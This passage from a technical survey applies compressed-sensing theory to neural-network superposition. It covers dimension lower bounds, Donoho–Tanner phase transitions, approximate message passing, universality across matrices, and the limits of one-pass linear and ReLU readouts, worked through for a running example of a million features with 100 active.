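All these balls lie inside a large ball around zero with radius 114.3, eight times the radius of each small ball. In d dimensions, the large ball's image has 8ᵈ times the volume of each small ball's image, so at most 8ᵈ small images fit inside it. The collection therefore contains at most 8ᵈ vectors, which gives d ≥ 188. For general C, the 8 becomes 4 + 2C. The logarithm of the collection's size grows in proportion to k log(m/k), and so does the bound on d.

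Most of the mathematics behind this uniform bound predates compressed sensing. Foucart derives a similar bound from work by Kashin, Garnaev and Gluskin in the 1970s and 1980s on how thin a slice through a high-dimensional solid can be. Do Ba and colleagues proved that the bound holds even for randomly drawn matrices that need to succeed on each x only with probability 3/4.

Their proof of this stronger result counts bits. Suppose that we round each coordinate of y to a number of bits proportional to log m. If y had to convey only one support, the count would give a weak result, because k log(m/k) bits fit into roughly k coordinates of that size. So they made y convey about log m supports at once. They took one vector from the collection for each of these supports, multiplied the vectors by increasing powers of a constant, and added them up. To the decoder, the largest vector looks like the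 sparse signal and the rest looks like weak features. Once the decoder has identified the largest vector, subtracting its contribution to y exposes the next largest. The message now carries log m times as many bits, so d must again be proportional to k log(m/k). (To stop errors from accumulating, the formal proof uses a communication game in which the receiver already knows the larger vectors.)

This also explains why storing positions in the digits fails. A stable decoder has to work for features of every size, so the low-order digits must remain available for weaker features. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the bound applies even to decoders with unlimited computational power, because it limits the information in y.

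### How precision and noise affect the count

The number of dimensions needed to identify a support depends on how many bits each dimension can carry. Shi and colleagues give the basic limit. If each coordinate lies between −R and R and only differences of at least r are distinguishable, then d coordinates can encode at most (1 + 2R/r)ᵈ distinguishable messages. Conveying 1,468 bits takes at least 1,468 dimensions at one bit each, or 184 at eight bits each. At 16 bits the minimum is only 92, but meeting it doesn't guarantee recovery, because this count leaves out the features' values and the requirement that the code be linear and stable.

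With Gaussian noise, a dimension whose signal has P times the variance of the noise can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + P) bits. When P = 1, this limit is half a bit, so identifying the support takes at least 2,937 dimensions. When P = 15, it is two bits, and the minimum falls to 734. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (2010) proves that the limit is achievable when the decoder knows the nonzero values and only has to find their positions. In that setting, the noise level determines the constant in front of the logarithm.

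Some disturbances don't require the logarithmic factor. Do Ba and colleagues tried to prove their random-matrix bound by adding random weak features to each vector in the collection, but found that a number of dimensions proportional to k was enough. In the running example, suppose the weak features' absolute values add up to 100, the same total as for the active features. Spread at random over a million positions, the weak features form a vector of length about 0.14, whereas the vector of active features has length 10. The disturbance in y is then too small to cause a decoding error. The lower bound therefore depends on less favourable weak features, and it doesn't show that a layer needs the logarithmic factor on typical inputs.

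Greater accuracy requires more measurements. The usual benchmark is the error of the best k-sparse approximation to x. Price and Woodruff (2011), in *(1+eps)-approximate Sparse Recovery*, showed that keeping the length of the error within a factor of 1 + ε of this benchmark takes on the order of (k/ε) log(m/k) measurements, so reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 requires about ten times as many.

Choosing each measurement after seeing the earlier results can lower the count. Price and Woodruff (2012), in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery*, report that on the order of k log log(m/k) measurements are then enough at a fixed accuracy. A layer modeled as y = Ax can't do this because its dictionary is the same for every input.

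### Storing a list instead of a sum

A nonlinear code can avoid the logarithmic factor. Do Ba and colleagues note that it can store the k largest values and their positions, which takes 200 numbers for 100 active features. The positions need about 20 bits each, or 2,000 bits in total. This is more than the 1,468 bits needed to identify the set of active features, because the list also records their order. The code still records which features are active, but it uses one exact number for each position.

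Such a list isn't of the form y = Ax, because adding the lists for two inputs doesn't produce the list for their combined features, and no feature has its own direction. The k log(m/k) lower bound therefore applies to a network only to the extent that it stores features linearly. A network that stored some of its features as a list could need fewer dimensions, but it would violate the linear representation hypothesis.

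### What the formula predicts for a million features

For m = 1,000,000 and k = 100, k ln(m/k) is about 921. But 921 dimensions may not be enough, because the scaling law doesn't specify the constant that multiplies this number. The base of the logarithm is also arbitrary, since changing it only changes the constant. With base 2, the same formula gives about 1,329.

The law does describe how the requirement grows. With ten times as many features, 921 becomes 1,151, an increase of 25 percent. With twice as many active features, it becomes 1,703, an increase of 85 percent. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows slowly as rarely active features are added, but almost in proportion to the number of features active on each input.

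The explicit constants in the proofs are very loose. To guarantee basis pursuit through the condition δ₂ₖ < 0.707, the matrix must approximately preserve the lengths of all 200-sparse vectors. If lengths may change by up to 30 percent, the argument by Baraniuk and colleagues requires about 522,000 dimensions. Foucart's version, with the constant 128 ln(9e)/δ², requires about 1.6 million, which is more than the number of features. For Gaussian matrices, bounding the distortion of each group of columns directly, instead of using a net, lowers the requirement to about 34,000. The packing argument with C = 2 gives a lower bound of 188, which is weaker than the elementary minimum of 2k = 200.

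Random inputs can need far fewer dimensions than these guarantees require. In the experiment by Bruckstein and colleagues with d = 100 and m = 200, basis pursuit succeeded up to about k = 26. At k = 26, k ln(m/k) is about 53, so the constant d / (k ln(m/k)) was a little under 2. A separate geometric calculation gives the exact constants for basis pursuit.

The constant matters even more when d is fixed and we want to know how many features fit. If d = Ck ln(m/k), where C is now the hidden constant, then m = k exp(d/(Ck)), so m depends exponentially on 1/C. For d = 4,096 and k = 100, C = 1 would allow about 6 × 10¹⁹ features, and C = 10 would allow only about 6,000.

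## Where exactly does recovery start to fail, and why is the boundary the same for many matrices?

For basis pursuit with a Gaussian matrix, a calculation from high-dimensional geometry replaces the unknown constant C in d = Ck ln(m/k) with an exact boundary. It also shows that when m is large, a small increase in k across this boundary takes basis pursuit from almost certain success to almost certain failure.

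### The Donoho–Tanner curve

Two ratios locate the breakdown: δ = d/m, the number of dimensions per feature, and ρ = k/d, the number of active features per dimension. (This δ is unrelated to the restricted isometry constant δₛ.) Hold both ratios fixed, give A independent Gaussian entries, and let m grow. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed universality of phase transitions in high-dimensional geometry*, summarise what they had proved in a series of earlier papers. There is a curve ρ*(δ) such that the fraction of k-sparse inputs that basis pursuit recovers tends to

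1 if ρ < ρ*(δ), and 0 if ρ > ρ*(δ)

The fraction counts each combination of active features and signs once. At δ = 1/2, the curve is at about 0.385, so in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 features, recovery goes from success to failure at about 1,576 active features. The curve falls to zero as δ shrinks and rises to 1 as d approaches m.

Donoho and Tanner call this sudden change a phase transition, a term from physics. Elhage and colleagues use the same term for jumps in their toy networks, but those jumps may have a different cause.

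### Counting the faces of a flattened solid

The proof counts the faces of a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The vectors x whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most 1 form a cross-polytope, which is a diamond for two features and an octahedron for three. With m features it has 2m corners, one for each feature and sign. Each choice of k active features and their signs corresponds to the face with those k corners. Multiplying by A projects the cross-polytope into d dimensions and sends its corners to the feature directions and their opposites.

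If the absolute values of x's entries add up to 1, x lies on a face of the original solid. If the flattening moves that face into the interior of the flattened solid, y is in the interior too, so some vector with a smaller sum of absolute values also fits y, and basis pursuit doesn't return x. If the face stays on the surface, no such vector exists, and x is the only answer as long as the columns of A have no special alignments. Basis pursuit therefore recovers exactly those combinations whose faces stay on the surface.

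For the three directions at 120 degrees, the octahedron flattens into a regular hexagon. All six of its corners become corners of the hexagon, so basis pursuit always recovers a single active feature. Only six of its 12 edges become sides of the hexagon, and each of these joins two features with opposite signs. This is why basis pursuit recovers (1, −1, 0) but not (1, 1, 0).

If feature values can't be negative, a simplex replaces the cross-polytope. It has only m corners, one for each feature. With three features it is a triangle, which stays a triangle when A maps it into the plane. All three edges are still edges, so any two active features can be recovered. The curve for the simplex is higher than the one for the cross-polytope, at 0.558 instead of 0.385 when δ = 1/2.

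For Gaussian matrices, a formula by Affentranger and Schneider gives the expected number of lost faces as a sum of products of angles between faces. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) uses this formula to find how fast the number grows. Suppose the total number of faces with k corners grows like exp(Fm) and the number of lost faces like exp(Lm). As long as L is smaller than F, the fraction lost is about exp(−(F − L)m), which is tiny for large m. The curve marks the value of ρ at which L reaches F. Because m multiplies the difference in the exponent, the transition becomes sharper as the problem gets larger.

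### Typical inputs and all inputs

Even a tiny fraction of the faces can be an enormous number, so the curve ρ*(δ), also called the weak threshold, covers only typical inputs. For basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse input, no face may disappear, which requires L to be negative. This condition defines a second, lower curve, the strong threshold. For 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 features, Donoho and Tanner's values give the following limits on k.

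| Feature values | Typical inputs (weak threshold) | All inputs (strong threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Either sign | 1,576 | 366 |
| Never negative | 2,286 | 547 |

Requiring a uniform guarantee therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of about four here. The gap remains large even with almost as many dimensions as features. As δ approaches 1, the strong threshold for values of either sign rises only to about 0.17, while the weak threshold approaches 1.

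### The limits for a million features

When there are far more features than dimensions, the weak threshold has a simple approximation. Donoho and Tanner proved in 2005 that for small δ it behaves like 1/(2 ln(1/δ)). Basis pursuit therefore recovers typical inputs up to about

k ≈ d/(2 ln(m/d))

The same approximation holds for nonnegative features, although the two curves differ much more at larger δ. Donoho and Tanner also showed that it stays valid when m grows much faster than d, as long as ln m stays small compared with d. The approximation is close to the exact curve for δ between 0.001 and 0.01 but poor at δ = 1/2, where it gives 0.72 instead of 0.385.

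For d = 4,096 dimensions and m = 1,000,000 features, the approximation and the exact curve both give a limit of about 373 active features. For k = 100 active features and the same m, the exact curve gives a minimum of about 1,310 dimensions and the approximation gives 1,325. Since k ln(m/k) is 921 here, the constant C is about 1.4.

For d = 4,096 and k = 100, the exact curve gives about six trillion features, a number that could not be determined by guessing C. The approximation gives about three trillion, because a 3 percent error in the permitted k changes m by a factor of two.

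If recovery must work for all inputs, the corresponding approximation is d/(2e ln(m/(d√π))), which gives 153 active features for 4,096 dimensions and a million features. The true figure is lower, because the strong threshold approaches this formula slowly from below. But a Gaussian matrix very probably still supports uniform recovery of far more active features than the 10 certified by the standard RIP estimate or the 32 that coherence could certify at best.

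### An iterative decoder with the same boundary

The angle formulas give little insight into why the boundary lies where it does. A much simpler derivation came from a search for faster algorithms. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, replaced the linear program with approximate message passing, an iterative decoder that only needs to multiply vectors by A and Aᵀ. It starts with the estimate x̂ = 0 and the residual r = y, and then repeats two steps:

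new x̂ = threshold(x̂ + Aᵀr)

new r = y − Ax̂ + (n/d) × old r

The second step uses the new x̂, and n is the number of its nonzero entries. The threshold function moves every entry toward zero by a fixed amount, and sets an entry to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that amount.

In the first pass, each entry of Aᵀr is a feature's value plus interference. With a Gaussian matrix, the interference is approximately Gaussian with variance ‖x‖²/d. The threshold removes most of it from the inactive features. In the next pass, the interference comes only from the remaining errors in x̂, so it is weaker and the estimate improves again.

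The term with the old residual keeps the interference behaving like fresh noise. Every pass uses the same matrix A, so the errors in x̂ become correlated with A, and the term cancels these correlations almost completely. Older iterative methods lack the term and fail at smaller k, even with the best possible thresholds.

State evolution is a formula that tracks the variance s² of the interference from pass to pass. Suppose the threshold is t times s, and s is already small compared with the active values. Each active feature then has an expected squared error of (1 + t²)s², where s² comes from the interference and t²s² from the shift toward zero. An inactive feature has an error only if its interference exceeds the threshold. Its expected squared error is B(t)s², with

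B(t) = 2[(1 + t²)Q(t) − tφ(t)]

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density, and Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds t. The interference variance in the next pass is the sum of all these errors divided by d. It is smaller than s² exactly when

d > k(1 + t²) + (m − k)B(t)

Minimizing the right side over t gives the boundary. For k = 100 and m = 1,000,000, the best t is about 3.24. The 100 active features account for 1,147 dimensions and the 999,900 inactive ones for 164. Apart from rounding, the total matches the 1,310 dimensions of the Donoho–Tanner curve. Each active feature uses about 11.5 dimensions, mostly because the threshold must be high enough to suppress interference in a million positions.

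If no feature can be negative, the decoder can set all negative entries to zero. The threshold function is then a ReLU with a negative bias. Only positive interference gets through, which halves B(t). At d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, this raises the limit from 373 to about 421 active features.

Donoho and colleagues found that this boundary agrees with the polytope curves to within numerical precision. In their simulations with m = 1,000, approximate message passing also began to fail at these curves. As with basis pursuit, the boundary doesn't depend on the sizes of the active values.

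### The dimension of a cone

A third derivation shows that sudden transitions are not limited to sparse vectors. Basis pursuit fails on x if there is a nonzero v with Av = 0 such that moving from x in the direction of v doesn't increase the sum of absolute values. The directions that don't increase this sum form a cone with its tip at zero. The vectors with Av = 0 form a flat space of m − d dimensions, whose orientation is random for a Gaussian matrix. The question is therefore how likely a randomly oriented flat space is to meet a fixed cone away from zero.

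Two randomly oriented flat spaces in m dimensions meet only at zero when their dimensions add up to at most m. If the cone were a flat space with D dimensions, it would therefore meet the matrix's null space, which has m − d dimensions, only at zero when D + (m − d) ≤ m, or d ≥ D. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) proved that a cone behaves in almost the same way if D is its statistical dimension. This is the expected squared length of a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers after it is projected onto the cone. For a flat space, it equals the ordinary dimension. For the cone of nonnegative vectors in 64 dimensions, it is 32, because the projection sets negative coordinates to zero, which halves the expected squared length.

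The result holds for every convex function that a decoder might minimise in place of the sum of absolute values, including those used to recover low-rank matrices. For basis pursuit, the statistical dimension is the smallest value of k(1 + t²) + (m − k)B(t) over t, up to a negligible error, so the state-evolution and geometric boundaries are the same.

The proof also limits how wide the transition can be. The probability of success is at most 1 percent at 7√m dimensions below the boundary and at least 99 percent at 7√m above it. For a million features this margin is 7,000 dimensions, which is useless when the boundary is at 1,310. *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (Oymak and Tropp, 2015) quotes a sharper version that replaces √m with the square root of the statistical dimension. That square root is only about 36 here, but it is multiplied by an unspecified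 constant.

In small problems, recovery starts to fail well before the curve. In the experiment by Bruckstein and colleagues with d = 100 and m = 200, the curve is at k = 38, but recovery was reliable only up to about k = 26. For 26 active features, the curve is at 78 dimensions, about 22 fewer than the 100 used in the experiment. This gap is consistent with a transition whose width is on the order of √200 ≈ 14.

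### Testing other matrices

The polytope proofs require a Gaussian matrix because they rely on its null space having a random orientation. But in simulations with other matrices, basis pursuit kept failing at the same boundary. In 2009, Donoho and Tanner tested this with eight other kinds of matrix. One kind had entries of 1 and −1 with equal probability, and another had entries of 0 and 1. Three had entries of −1, 0 and 1 in different proportions, and one was a sparse matrix with the same number of ones in every column. The remaining two consisted of randomly chosen rows of a cosine transform or of a Hadamard matrix, which has entries of 1 and −1 and perpendicular rows.

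The experiments tested each kind of matrix on inputs with random supports, once with values of either sign and once with nonnegative values. They included 2,948,000 optimisations in 16,984 settings and took 6.8 years of processor time. Most problems had 200, 400 or 1,600 features, and a recovery counted as successful if it was accurate to six digits. In every case, the line at which half of the attempts succeeded lay close to the Gaussian curve. The width of the transition, measured in ρ, shrank in proportion to 1/√m.

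The statistical analysis tested two hypotheses. Strict universality means that success rates are identical to the Gaussian ones at every problem size. The data ruled this out, because the differences from the Gaussian rates changed systematically with δ, and for some matrices at m = 200 the 50 percent line was noticeably too low. Asymptotic universality means only that the differences vanish as m grows. The data were consistent with this, since the differences shrank roughly like 1/√m, and by m = 1,600 the lines that had been too low had moved back to the curve.

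In the matrices with entries of 0 and 1, any two columns share about half of their ones, so the cosine between them is about 1/2 and the coherence theorem guarantees recovery only for k = 1. Basis pursuit still followed the Gaussian curve. The large overlaps all come from one direction that every column shares, and projecting this direction out of y removes only one dimension. High coherence of this kind therefore has almost no effect on where recovery fails.

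### What mathematicians have proved since

State evolution suggests why the distribution of the matrix entries shouldn't matter. The interference in each position is a sum of many small, nearly independent terms, so, as in the central limit theorem, it is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual terms.

In *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms*, Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2015) turned this idea into a proof. They wrote each iterate of an approximate message passing algorithm as a sum of products of matrix entries. As m grows, only the means and variances of the entries still affect the result. The weak threshold is therefore the same for all matrices with independent entries of mean zero and equal variance, provided that very large entries are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. The researchers also assumed that every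 entry contains a small Gaussian component, but they regard this requirement as an artefact of their method.

Oymak and Tropp removed this requirement with a different proof. They showed that the statistical dimension marks the boundary for any matrix whose entries are independent and symmetric, with equal variance and slightly more than four bounded moments. Extreme entries can therefore be much more common than in a Gaussian matrix, and any fixed proportion of the entries, short of all of them, can be zero. But their theorem locates the boundary only up to an error that is small compared with m. With a million features and 100 active ones, the boundary is at 0.13 percent of m, so an error that is small compared with m could still be larger than the boundary itself.

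The matrix's entries don't have to be independent either. Any matrix factors into a rotation that acts on x, a set of stretching factors called singular values, and a second rotation. *On the Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation* (Abbara, Baker and colleagues, 2019) considers matrices whose first rotation is uniformly random and independent of the other two factors. If there is no noise and no singular value is zero, the decoder can undo those two factors by multiplying y by a known matrix. This leaves d rows of a random rotation, whatever the singular values were. Gaussian matrices belong to this family, so all its members share the Gaussian boundary.

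Abbara and colleagues also ran simulations with matrices that their argument doesn't cover, including cosine and Hadamard matrices and the outputs of a random neural network layer with a ReLU, sign or tanh nonlinearity. All of them followed the Donoho–Tanner curve. The layer's weights and inputs were random Gaussian numbers, so the result doesn't extend to trained networks.

The Gaussian boundary is most surprising for matrices with almost no randomness. Dudeja, Sen and Lu (2022) report in *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices* that Monajemi and colleagues observed it for several fully deterministic matrices, including the dictionary of spikes and sine waves and several equiangular tight frames. So on typical inputs, even dictionaries that meet the Welch bound do no better than random ones.

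Dudeja and colleagues proved a related result for two matrices that have the same distribution of singular values. For each matrix A, in AᵀA and each of its powers, the diagonal entries must be almost equal and the others no larger than about 1/√m. Each column of A is also multiplied by a random sign. This changes nothing if the feature values already have random signs, but it is a real restriction if they are never negative.

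Under these conditions, the two matrices give the same average error for a broad class of decoders. Basis pursuit is not in this class, because the proof requires either a strongly curved penalty or a matrix with no null space. The class does include a close relative of basis pursuit that adds a small multiple of the sum of squares to the sum of absolute values. For deterministic matrices and basis pursuit itself, the evidence in these papers is experimental.

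### What universality leaves out

Universality has exceptions. If every entry of A is 1, all features have the same direction and recovery is impossible. The theorems exclude such cases by requiring independent entries, random rotations or small overlaps. None covers a dictionary in which groups of features have similar directions.

Universality also fails for the strong threshold. With a Gaussian matrix of 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 features, basis pursuit recovers every input with up to about 366 active features. With the spike and sine wave dictionary of the same size, the comb already rules out uniform recovery at k = 64. On typical inputs, both dictionaries reach about 1,576. Because a Gaussian matrix is random, this higher limit also applies to any input chosen before the matrix is drawn, including the comb. A fixed dictionary reaches it only when the inputs are random.

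Noise also limits universality. The argument by Abbara and colleagues undoes the singular values of A, which would amplify noise in some directions more than others. When there is noise, the accuracy of recovery therefore depends on the singular values, so matrices with the same noiseless boundary can perform differently. Oymak and Tropp give other examples of quantities that vary between matrices with independent entries, such as the largest factor by which A stretches any vector in a given set.

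### Other decoders have other boundaries

The Donoho–Tanner curve describes basis pursuit and doesn't limit other decoders. In *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013) replaced the threshold function in approximate message passing with other denoisers, which are functions that estimate a signal from a noisy copy. Each denoiser has its own boundary, where d/m equals the denoiser's average squared error per entry for noise of variance 1, with the best tuning and the least favourable sparse signal. Soft thresholding, the function described above, gives the Donoho–Tanner curve.

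An ideal decoder would know the probability distribution of the feature values and have unlimited computing power. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) proves that the recovery boundary for such a decoder lies where d/m equals the information dimension of a single entry of x, which measures how fast the number of bits needed to describe the entry grows with the required precision. Each additional binary digit of precision takes one more bit for a value from a continuous distribution and none for an exact zero. If an entry is nonzero with probability k/m and its nonzero values are continuous, its information dimension is therefore k/m. The ideal decoder then needs only slightly more than k dimensions, or just over 100 for k = 100, compared with 1,310 for basis pursuit. The paper also shows that random linear measurements reach this boundary, so no nonlinear encoding of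 x could improve on it.

No known efficient algorithm reaches the ideal boundary in general. The best one that Abbara and colleagues discuss is approximate message passing with a denoiser matched to the distribution of the feature values. It always needs fewer dimensions than basis pursuit, but it still fails for a range of d in which x is recoverable in principle. Neither its boundary nor the ideal one changes between matrices with suitably scaled independent entries. Its improvement over basis pursuit depends on knowing the distribution of the active values, which basis pursuit doesn't require.

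## How many dimensions are needed when features are read out in one pass?

Basis pursuit and approximate message passing solve a separate problem for each activation vector, but a neuron in the next layer or the encoder of a sparse autoencoder makes one pass with fixed weights. A one-pass readout needs more dimensions than basis pursuit. How many more depends on whether it must work on every input or only on most, and on how much error is acceptable.

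### One linear map for every input

Garg and colleagues study the strictest version of the problem, which they call linear compressed sensing. They look for a dictionary A and one probe bᵢ per feature such that

|bᵢ·Ax − xᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every x with at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1. The values need a limit because the error of a linear readout grows in proportion to them. For a fixed tolerance ε, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

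The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses nearly orthogonal directions. Each direction has length one and serves as its own probe. The error on feature i is then the sum of xⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ) over the other active features, which is at most kμ, where μ is the mutual coherence. A dictionary with μ below ε/k therefore keeps the error below ε for every input.

Random signs provide such a dictionary. If every entry of A is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, the inner product of two columns is the average of d random signs. It exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of columns, so a suitable matrix exists once m² exp(−dμ²/2) is below 1, which means

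d > 4 ln m/μ² = 4k² ln m/ε²

For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with d. With ε = 1/2 and at most five active features, 4,096 dimensions can hold about 28,000 features, and doubling the dimensions squares that number to about 780 million. But the required d rises steeply with k. For a million features, 100 of them active, the formula gives 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give each feature its own dimension.

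### Why the square of k is unavoidable

Shi and colleagues point out that, because of the Welch bound, any proof based on coherence requires at least about k²/ε² dimensions. This doesn't rule out needing fewer dimensions with a better choice of probes, which can differ from the feature directions. The lower bound by Garg and colleagues applies to every choice of probes.

Their proof uses the m-by-m table of inner products bᵢ·aⱼ. Row i lists how much each feature adds to the readout of feature i. The diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, and the rank of the table is at most d.

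In a working readout, no row can have 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. If row i had that many, at least k of them would have the same sign. Setting the features for k of those entries to 1 and all others to 0 would move the readout of feature i more than ε away from its correct value of zero. The rest of the proof shows that such a row must exist if d is too small.

Alon proved that a matrix close to the identity has high rank. If an n-by-n matrix has ones on its diagonal and all other entries are below η in absolute value, its rank is at least a constant times log n/(η² log(1/η)), provided η lies between 1/√n and 1/2. Setting η to about ε/k gives the factor k²/log k. Applied to the whole table, the theorem shows only that a small d forces at least one large off-diagonal entry, but the proof needs 2k of them in the same row.

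Garg and colleagues therefore apply it to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features. If d is below Alon's bound for groups of this size, every group contains a pair of features with a large entry between them. Now draw a graph with one point per feature and a line for each such pair. Any r points have at least one line among them. Turán's theorem, a classical result on how few lines such a graph can have, gives at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines. Each line accounts for at least one large entry, so the average row has at least

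m/(2r) − 1/2 = 2k

of them, and some row has at least 2k. For a million features and k = 10, for example, every group of 24,390 features would contain an interfering pair, and some probe would pick up at least 20 other features too strongly.

Alon's theorem requires η to be above 1/√n, so the lower bound holds only if the tolerance ε is larger than about 2.24k^(3/2)/√m. With a million features, ε must be above about 0.07 at k = 10 and above about 2.24 at k = 100. A tolerance of 2.24 is useless, because a readout that always returns zero has an error of at most 1. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in k on the order of log m, which is about 14 here.

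A simpler argument covers k = 100. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove a version of the Welch bound for arbitrary probes. If every diagonal entry of the table is 1, the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at least m(m − d)/d, so the average row has a sum of at least m/d − 1. Suppose the tolerance is 1/2. After scaling each row so that its diagonal entry is 1, any k off-diagonal entries with the same sign add up to less than 1 in absolute value. The squares of the k largest positive and k largest negative entries therefore contribute less than 2 in total, and every other entry is below 1/k. So

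m/d − 1 < 2 + m/k²

For a million features with 100 active, the right side is 102, and a uniform linear readout needs at least 9,700 dimensions. About 39,000 dimensions would be enough if an equiangular tight frame with a million directions exists at that size, because its coherence would be just below 1/200.

### Adding a bias and an activation function

With two rare features in one dimension, a ReLU readout did far better than a linear one. But Garg and colleagues proved that a nonlinearity doesn't lower the uniform bound.

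A weaker requirement is that features take the values 0 and 1 and the readout be positive exactly when the feature is active. Applying an increasing activation function to the weighted sum doesn't help, because it preserves order. If its output separates the active cases from the inactive ones, the weighted sum already does so at some threshold. A row with 2k large entries again leads to a contradiction, because k of them can push an inactive feature's readout above its threshold, or at least as high as it would be if only that feature were active. The number of dimensions needed therefore still grows almost as fast as k². For a million binary features with 100 active, the simpler argument gives a minimum of about 9,600 dimensions with a threshold, compared with 9,700 without one.

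The two-feature example is consistent with the theorem, because the ReLU fails when both features are active. The theorem covers only readout in one pass, and Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders as an open problem.

### Feature directions need not be orthogonal

Two feature directions, such as those for "cat" and "happy", may overlap as long as each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to the other's direction. Garg and colleagues use this to build a dictionary that works with a linear readout even though it looks unsuitable for one.

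Start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors cᵢ. Add two dimensions, and let u and v be the unit vectors along them. Then set

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3u and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3v

Any two feature directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, because they share a large component along u. Any two probes also have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe. But u and v are perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ, so bᵢ·aⱼ equals cᵢ·cⱼ and the readout is as accurate as before.

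However, the probes are about 3.2 times as long, so they amplify any noise in the activations by the same factor. Garg and colleagues proved that if no direction or probe is longer than 1 and the tolerance shrinks to zero, each probe must line up with its own feature's direction, and different features must have orthogonal directions. The encoder and decoder weights of a sparse autoencoder often differ for the same feature, which has led to some confusion about which is the feature's true direction. In this framework, they serve different purposes and need not match.

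### Interference on typical inputs

Inputs on which all the interference has the same sign determine the uniform bounds. In a dictionary of random unit vectors, a typical inner product is about 1/√d in size. If k of them have the same sign, they add up to about k/√d. If the signs are random, they largely cancel, and the total is about √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (2026) starts from this second figure to study what a single layer of threshold units can compute. With 100 active features and 15,300 dimensions, the two totals are 0.81 and 0.08, so a threshold at 1/2 would fail in the first case but have a wide margin in the second.

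Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a bound with explicit constants. Fix the set of active features first. Then draw the feature directions independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, and let the active values be anything between −1 and 1 that doesn't depend on the directions. Each probe is again the feature's own direction. With no noise, every one of the m estimates is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − q if

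d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/q)

The proof uses the moments of the inner product between two random unit vectors to show that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance 1/d. The interference on one feature is a sum of at most k such terms, so it exceeds ε with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). Summing this probability over all m features gives the result. The same argument applied to m²/2 pairs, with a limit of ε/k for each, produced k² log m. Bounding the sum directly saves a factor of about k because it accounts for cancellation between the terms.

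For a million features, 100 active ones, a tolerance of 1/2 and a failure rate of 1 percent, the bound is about 15,300 dimensions. This is slightly high, since treating the interference as exactly Gaussian gives about 13,100. Vompa compared this kind of estimate with simulations of 40,000 trials per setting, for up to 24 active features, 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. The estimated failure rates approached the observed ones as failures became rare, as they must be for a reliable readout.

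In Vompa's theorem, the dictionary is random, whereas a trained network has one dictionary and many inputs. The result carries over if the inputs are also random and independent of the dictionary. For example, if the failure rate across all dictionaries and inputs is 1 percent, then at least 90 percent of dictionaries fail on at most 10 percent of inputs. The result doesn't carry over to a dictionary that training has adapted to the inputs, because features that often occur together may then have related directions.

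Reducing the tolerance from 1/2 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by 25, to about 382,000 dimensions. Basis pursuit returns exact values from 1,310 dimensions, and Vompa also proposes an autoencoder that refines its estimates over several passes to overcome the limits of a single pass. If all active features have the value 1 and the readout only has to identify which features are active, one pass can work with fewer dimensions. Because inactive features far outnumber active ones, raising the threshold from 1/2 to about 0.6 lowers the Gaussian estimate to about 9,300 dimensions.

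### Recovering the support with a ReLU

Ivanitskiy and colleagues keep the dictionary fixed and make the input random. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the readout is ReLU(AᵀAx + b), as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. For unit-length directions, each feature's bias is −1/2 minus the average interference it receives. The readout succeeds if its outputs are positive for exactly the active features.

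Their theorem uses only two properties of the dictionary, its coherence and the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. It is simplest when the directions have length one and AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, a condition that defines a tight frame. The variance of the interference is then at most k/d, where k = pm is the average number of active features, and recovery succeeds with probability at least 1 − q if

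k ≤ d (1/(8 ln(2m/q)) − μ/6)

If the coherence μ is negligible, the bound reduces to Vompa's with a tolerance of 1/2, which again gives 15,300 dimensions in the running example. If μ equals the Welch bound, the requirement is about 18,700. At larger values of μ, the bound can fail to give any guarantee. For a million features and a failure rate of 1 percent, this happens once μ reaches 0.04, although recovery may still work.

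For inputs with at most k active features and no assumption about which ones, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an exact test. When feature i is inactive, its readout before the bias can be as high as the sum of the k largest positive inner products between aᵢ and the other directions. When it is active, the readout can be as low as 1 minus the sum of the k − 1 largest negative ones, counted by absolute value. A bias that separates the two cases exists exactly when

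sum of the k largest positive inner products + sum of the k − 1 largest negative ones < 1

Recovery works on every input if and only if this holds for every feature. Unlike the null space property, this condition is easy to check, because it depends only on the inner products between pairs of directions.

In an equiangular tight frame, every inner product is μ or −μ. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that if m is greater than d + 1, at least one feature has enough inner products of both signs to make the worst case possible. The test then becomes (2k − 1)μ < 1, or

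k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

This is the condition in the coherence theorem for basis pursuit. Basis pursuit can succeed beyond this limit, but the ReLU readout fails on some input as soon as the limit is reached.

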